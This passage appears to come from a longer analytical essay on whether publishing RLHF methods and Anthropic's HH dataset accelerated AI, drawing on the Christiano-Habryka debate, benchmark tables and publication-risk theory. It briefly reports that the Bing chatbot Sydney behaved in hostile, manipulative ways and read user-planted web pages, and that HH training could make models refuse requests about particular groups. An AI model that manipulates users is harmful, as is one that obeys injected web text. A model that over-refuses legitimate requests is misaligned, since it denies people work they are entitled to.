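In 2022 Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organization compile a set of preferences for everyone to use. No organization appears to have taken on this role for the leading developers. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an assistant, and trained a model on the result. This project differed from the 2022 proposal because Anthropic helped organize it and it produced a list of principles rather than preference data.

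Other groups are now writing principles without Anthropic. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model whose developers rejected commercial constitutions because companies can change them and are not accountable to the public. They used the Public AI constitutional project, which invites public contributions, though they admit that getting a model to follow its principles remains an aspiration. *Living constitutions* (2026) also compares Claude's constitution with a participatory alternative. Such projects are more useful now than they would have been in 2021 because, with Constitutional AI, a model can turn written principles into preference pairs.

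Bai and colleagues also wanted companies to keep alignment data separate from commercial data so that they could share the alignment data. Anthropic had done so with HH by paying workers to hold the conversations. The two kinds of data are harder to separate now because the constitution covers safety, ethics and being useful to paying customers in a single document, and one ranking of two responses may reflect all three.

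The privacy problem that worried the researchers in 2022 is easier to avoid when Claude writes both the conversations and the rankings, because a company could release them without exposing what any customer said. Anthropic could still have good reasons to keep such data private, since releasing it might help attackers find weaknesses in Claude's safeguards or help competitors copy its abilities.

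## Did publishing speed up capable assistants?

Some people who worry about advanced AI think RLHF research did harm by making language models good enough to sell. They argue that work like Anthropic's brought money and companies into the field before anyone knew how to make more powerful systems safe. Defenders reply that similar assistants would have arrived at almost the same time without the research.

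People who argue about this question often conflate doing research, publishing a method and releasing data. A company can develop RLHF and launch a product without telling anyone how it works. It can also publish the method but keep the data private, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Anthropic did the research, published the method and released much of the data, but the best-known debate is about OpenAI's research.

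### Capability externalities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) illustrate the concern by imagining a researcher who wants to improve a model's score on a safety measure. The researcher might find a change that affects only safety, or one that also makes the model better at tasks in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the general improvement a capabilities externality. They don't consider it bad in itself, since a smarter model may avoid more accidents. But a smarter model is also more useful to someone with harmful aims, so the overall effect on safety is unclear.

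One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is training on human preferences, for which they cite Anthropic's RLHF paper. People prefer answers from smarter models, so a model trained on people's preferences about summaries or code may simply become smarter, even if researchers call those preferences "human values". They want researchers to measure how a method affects both safety and capabilities. Anthropic had done roughly this in 2022, but it welcomed the capability gains in its larger models as a sign that alignment training was worth adopting.

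A later experiment allows their test to be applied to HH. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from a version of Tülu 2, an open assistant with 13 billion parameters, that had received only supervised training. They then used DPO to train a separate model on each of 14 preference datasets. The table shows scores for the base model, the supervised model and two of the DPO models.

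| Model | Factual knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 52.0 | 37.0 | 30.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | not tested |
| Supervised training | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| Supervised training, then HH | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| Supervised training, then UltraFeedback | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |

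HH improved truthfulness and safety but slightly lowered scores for knowledge, reasoning and coding. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, these results look more like a safety improvement than a capability externality. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, led to better reasoning than HH and much better instruction-following, but barely improved safety. HH still had the highest average score of the six human-labelled datasets, at 58.1, compared with 56.8 for the supervised model.

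The experiment can't settle the question, because it used one fairly small model that was already a competent assistant. It also didn't measure commercial appeal, which is mostly what the argument about ChatGPT concerns. A model may do no better on a coding test and still attract far more customers because it is pleasant to talk to and rarely embarrasses its owner.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended the work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He published the post in January, about two months after ChatGPT's launch. Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, was his manager at OpenAI when the work began and persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead of simulated feedback.

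Christiano gave several reasons for thinking that RLHF had not sped up AI very much. Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and developers could have fixed many obvious problems in cruder ways. Other people would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to be small, because they are a small part of the field and are not trying to accelerate it.

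He also doubted that holding back would have achieved much. If models had stayed awkward to use, people would have underestimated them for longer and then raised spending more abruptly when they noticed what the models could do. In a later footnote, he guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including early language-model training, had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. That might have brought powerful AI a few days closer.

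He claimed the benefit of RLHF was that it prepared the way for harder safety research, such as having AI systems help people judge answers they cannot check alone. But he conceded that much of this follow-up work had not gone well with models like GPT-3. He had expected some of it to succeed with models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

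Another commenter challenged the defence by arguing that if companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, the research did little good as well as little harm. This is overstated, because having a technique a year earlier can matter even if it was bound to arrive. But anyone who dismisses a publication's harm because the technique would have been adopted anyway should discount its benefits for the same reason.

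### The $10 billion reply

The main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. He argued that RLHF was nearly the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he thought it had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, with at least half of that due to RLHF. After reading that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

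Habryka also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon. GPT-3 had been available for a long time, yet the only other capabilities-focused laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF training was Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had described Sparrow, an assistant trained with RLHF, in September 2022. That work was not fully independent either, because Geoffrey Irving had moved to DeepMind after leading early RLHF work on language models at OpenAI.

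Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try. In his view, people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and they would have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared, if not before. He expected that a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

As evidence, he compared two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF and text-davinci-002 with supervised training, and he had seen only modest differences between them. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days had noticed a big improvement from the base model to text-davinci-002, but much less clear improvement after that. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and had noticed almost immediately that ChatGPT was better.

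The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had apparently trained text-davinci-002 on model responses that human reviewers rated highly, so that model had also learned from human judgments. The two models may also have had different training data.

The Tülu 2 results give Christiano's view some support. Supervised training raised the reasoning score by about 11 points, and DPO with UltraFeedback added only three more. But Tülu 2's supervised examples included answers from OpenAI's models, which had already been trained with RLHF. Training by imitation is easier with a good assistant to copy, and in 2022 hardly anyone outside a few companies had access to one.

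### From dollars to weeks

Christiano at first thought $10 billion was far too much to attribute to one product. He asked Habryka how large total AI investment was and how much credit that left for GPT-4, Google, better chips and everything else. Habryka guessed that companies and governments would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year and products such as ChatGPT accounted for about half of that variation. By those estimates, products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that.

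This removed much of the disagreement. Christiano had not realized how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, and he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. A later comment also corrected the arithmetic in a way that helped Habryka. Independent causes add up by their squares, so 100 causes that each move investment by $10 billion would together produce a typical variation of only $100 billion:

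√(100 × 10²) = 100.

The total could therefore include many $10 billion effects. Another commenter thought the total was too high and guessed that the major technology companies would together invest about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for newer companies would give $150 billion, and ChatGPT's share would be nearly 7%.

Christiano then estimated how much time the extra spending would save. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2% to 5% for one year would save between one and two and a half weeks. He guessed that a one-year increase would save less than a week, presumably because each additional dollar buys less progress than the last. If the increase lasted, he guessed it would save one or two weeks. He guessed one to four weeks for the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT.

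| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | Easy access to a conversational model | RLHF |
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | Accepts $10 billion, or 2% to 5% | $10 billion, raised by half after the growth figures |
| How much sooner advanced AI arrives | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's estimate was longer because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building advanced AI than most investment does. He guessed each dollar would count three to five times as much. He also allowed for the chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than its average effect suggests. He worried most about the number of companies involved, because Microsoft and Google seemed to him less careful than the laboratories then in the lead.

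Habryka and Christiano both acknowledged that their figures are guesses, and the figures describe ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka thought RLHF deserved at least half the credit, which by his numbers would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought supervised training would have done nearly as well, which would make RLHF's contribution much less than his one to four weeks. Their disagreement about time therefore depends on how good an assistant OpenAI could have made without RLHF.

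### Bing's chatbot as a test

In February 2023, Microsoft gave its search engine Bing a chatbot that soon became notorious for hostile and manipulative conversations. Habryka saw it as evidence for his view. The writer Gwern had guessed that the chatbot, known internally as Sydney, was an early version of GPT-4 with supervised training and little or no RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed the part about GPT-4. If the rest was also right, the public had seen what happened when a company combined a stronger base model with the next best training method after RLHF, a result Habryka called "economically unviable".

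Another commenter agreed with Gwern about the training but not with Habryka's conclusion. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF. Microsoft may simply have done the supervised training badly. Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Bing also read live web pages, including some that users had written to influence it.

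A commentary in Communications of the ACM offered a rival explanation for Bing's troubles, suggesting that Microsoft might have applied an existing RLHF model to a newer language model and found that it did not work. In that case, the troubles would show that RLHF is hard to transfer, but would not show how well a company can do without it.

One commenter in the thread guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones, which may explain why the two sides read the evidence so differently. Christiano's comparisons would mostly not show the reduction in bad answers, but a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot would care about it a great deal. If the commenter is right, training for harmlessness may have done as much to make chatbots marketable as training for helpfulness did. That would be awkward for Anthropic, because its harmlessness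 data seem the easiest part of its release to defend.

### Anthropic's published methods

Nothing in this exchange shows that Anthropic's publications sped anything up. OpenAI had worked on RLHF since 2017, paid its own labelers, and described InstructGPT a month before Anthropic's main paper appeared. Even if Habryka is right about the $10 billion, it resulted from OpenAI's research and its decision to launch ChatGPT. Critics of Anthropic's openness have to show that some other developer built a capable assistant sooner because of it.

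By March 2022, OpenAI had already given competitors the most important information, the recipe for InstructGPT and its value to a business. Anthropic's paper added advice on weekly retraining, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and how much data to buy. This advice was more useful to laboratories already running RLHF than to those deciding whether to start. The open replications of 2023 mostly followed OpenAI's procedure.

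Some knowledge also moved between companies without publication. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, thanks Ben Mann and Jared Kaplan, both founders of Anthropic, for their comments. Withholding Anthropic's paper would not have kept its methods from people with such contacts, although it might have kept them from Meta or volunteers.

The paper probably saved a large company weeks of trial and error rather than many months. This is a rough judgment because no company appears to have published an estimate. Meta credits Anthropic for several techniques in Llama 2, but it could have built an assistant without them.

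The Constitutional AI paper is more likely to have caused a real speed-up. It helped start the use of cheap model-written labels such as UltraFeedback's, and the scores above suggest that UltraFeedback had a larger effect on capabilities than HH. But Christiano recalled that his group at OpenAI had also discussed using a model's predictions of human judgments instead of collecting new ones. And once GPT-4 was on sale in 2023, asking it to compare answers was a fairly obvious thing to try. The paper may have brought forward the use of model-written labels by some months, but probably not by years.

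### Who needed the data

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that a publication most helps groups in a "Goldilocks zone", which are capable enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. The zone depends on what a developer releases. An original insight helps strong researchers, code helps people who could not have written it, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

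Preference data mainly help people who can train a model but cannot pay for labels. At $1 a label, the low end of Lambert's 2026 price range for human comparisons, labeling all of HH would cost about $162,000. Meta could easily afford that, but most university groups could not. The last column below gives rough upper estimates based on published dates and quantities.

| Group | Alternative to HH | Time HH probably saved |
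|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own comparisons, from before HH's release | None that anyone has shown |
| Large companies such as Meta | Paying for their own labels | Weeks |
| Start-ups and volunteer projects with enough computers | Smaller or less suitable public datasets | Up to about eight months |
| Students and small university groups | Waiting for another free dataset | Up to about eight months |

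The eight months run from February 2023, when the earliest firmly dated uses of HH occurred, to about October, when UltraFeedback appeared. HH probably saved less time than that, because the first of these projects already had access to a large Stanford collection of preferences, OpenAssistant's volunteers were producing their own data, and anyone could train on ChatGPT's answers. Meta saved time by using HH to train early reward models while its own labels were still arriving.

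The earliest firmly dated uses came ten months after Anthropic released the first comparisons. If a lack of preference data had been the main obstacle, developers would probably have rushed to use HH in 2022. Small developers were also waiting for better base models and working software, and many had no strong reason to build a chatbot until ChatGPT showed how popular one could be. Some earlier uses may have gone unrecorded, but they did not produce a well-known assistant.

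Developers also needed the right training method to get the full benefit of the data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), a model trained on HH scored 0.532 after supervised training, 0.615 after DPO and 0.718 after PPO, where higher is better. Human evaluators preferred the PPO model's responses 45% of the time and the DPO model's 29%, with the rest tied. With only the first batch of helpfulness comparisons, DPO scored 0.544, hardly better than supervised training. The groups that most needed free data were also the most likely to choose DPO, because it was easier to run.

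Any head start that HH gave has probably ended. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five open preference datasets, chosen because they often appear in research papers and online collections, and HH is not among them.

HH's release probably had a very small effect on the most capable assistants and a larger effect on how many people could build modest assistants. Leading companies could still have benefited indirectly, by hiring engineers who had learned from working with HH or by using tools developed with it. DPO is the best example of such a tool, since its inventors tested it on HH. But they also got clearer results on OpenAI's summarization comparisons, so they would probably have published it without HH.

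### When publication helps defenders

Besides competition between companies, another possible harm is deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. How much it helps defenders also depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily it can spread.

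Publishing a software flaw often does more good than harm, because a programmer can usually write a fix within weeks and automatic updates can install it on millions of computers. Many misuses of AI are harder to defend against because they exploit ordinary social habits. In one case that Shevlane and Dafoe cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

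Anthropic's harmlessness prompts do fairly well on this test. Meta, NVIDIA and IBM used them to build safety filters, and a company can apply a filter to all its users at once, much like a software fix. Attackers gained less, because they could already write harmful requests themselves. But filters don't protect against someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it without one.

The helpfulness comparisons are harder to assess, because they can help someone build an assistant that complies with harmful requests. But an attacker has easier options than training an assistant from scratch. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. The 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, which cover everyday advice, would be of little use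 for that purpose.

Shevlane and Dafoe object to an argument this section has relied on. Researchers often excuse a risky publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This objection is serious. Suppose either OpenAI's paper or Anthropic's would have been enough to teach everyone RLHF. Withholding just one would have changed nothing, so each company could truthfully say its own paper had no effect, even though the two together had a large one.

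Small counterfactual effects therefore show that Anthropic alone could not have prevented the spread of RLHF, but not that publishing such methods is a wise rule. The rule matters more for methods than for HH, because no other leading company was about to release a similar dataset of human choices between an assistant's answers.

### The case for restraint

The case for restraint can hold even if HH made no model smarter. Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, argues that alignment techniques make models easier to sell by keeping them acceptable to customers, governments and the press. He thinks RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch and that ChatGPT helped start a race to build superintelligence. Others can then adapt the same techniques for systems with fewer restraints. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster,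 though he hopes he is completely wrong.

Publication adds to this worry because a company can withdraw a product or charge for it, but can't take back a method that thousands of people have read. If many laboratories each sped up the field by a few weeks through publishing, the total could matter, since safety researchers might have used that time. Anthropic accepted part of this reasoning in 2023, when it said that it generally did not publish capabilities research.

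Nielsen doesn't estimate how much faster the race became, and his argument is mostly about doing the work rather than publishing it. If RLHF is dangerous because it makes a product attractive, then a secret version inside one company is dangerous too. Secrecy might even favour the largest companies, which could afford to collect their own labels. Nielsen suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. By that test, releasing HH looks better than keeping it private, because it gave universities and volunteers something the big companies already had. But Nielsen is particularly interested in capacity for governance and defence, whereas many users of HH were building ordinary chatbots.

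Christiano responds to the wider argument by saying that the most useful safety research will happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. If so, a delay in 2022 would have been worth less than it appears, because few people were ready to use it well. This is plausible but hard to test. It also requires safety research to speed up when capable systems arrive, which depends on companies giving researchers enough time and access.

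### The case for openness

The strongest argument for openness is that companies are poor judges of their own methods. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about a paper on RLHF's flaws, argues that disclosure gives companies a reason to behave more safely and gives outsiders a way to hold them accountable. Disclosure would also help safety researchers understand RLHF and follow progress on its problems.

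HH is unusually good evidence for this. Outsiders counted its harmful and useless answers, found that training on it could make models refuse requests about particular groups, and checked Anthropic's conclusions about flattery. They could not have done this from the paper alone, and they did not need Anthropic's permission, which matters when the results may embarrass the company. Even a few readers can help. The InstructGPT paper thanks Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin for pointing out that OpenAI's automatic measure overstated its gains in truthfulness.

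The best reply is that Anthropic could have obtained much of this scrutiny without giving the data to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe mention sharing some knowledge or tools only with the scientific community. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it let three outside groups study how people use Claude. Also, fewer than half of the 100 papers on HH's influence that auditors read were about safety, so much of the benefit went to general research on training models.

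But restricted access would have excluded many of the people who found HH's faults, because a company is unlikely to know in advance who they will be. The first outside audit came about two years after the release, and some of the most detailed checks appeared in 2026. A small group chosen in 2022 would have had to include the right people and keep them interested for years. Restricting the dataset would have lost much of this scrutiny and delayed competitors only briefly, since they could replace the data cheaply.
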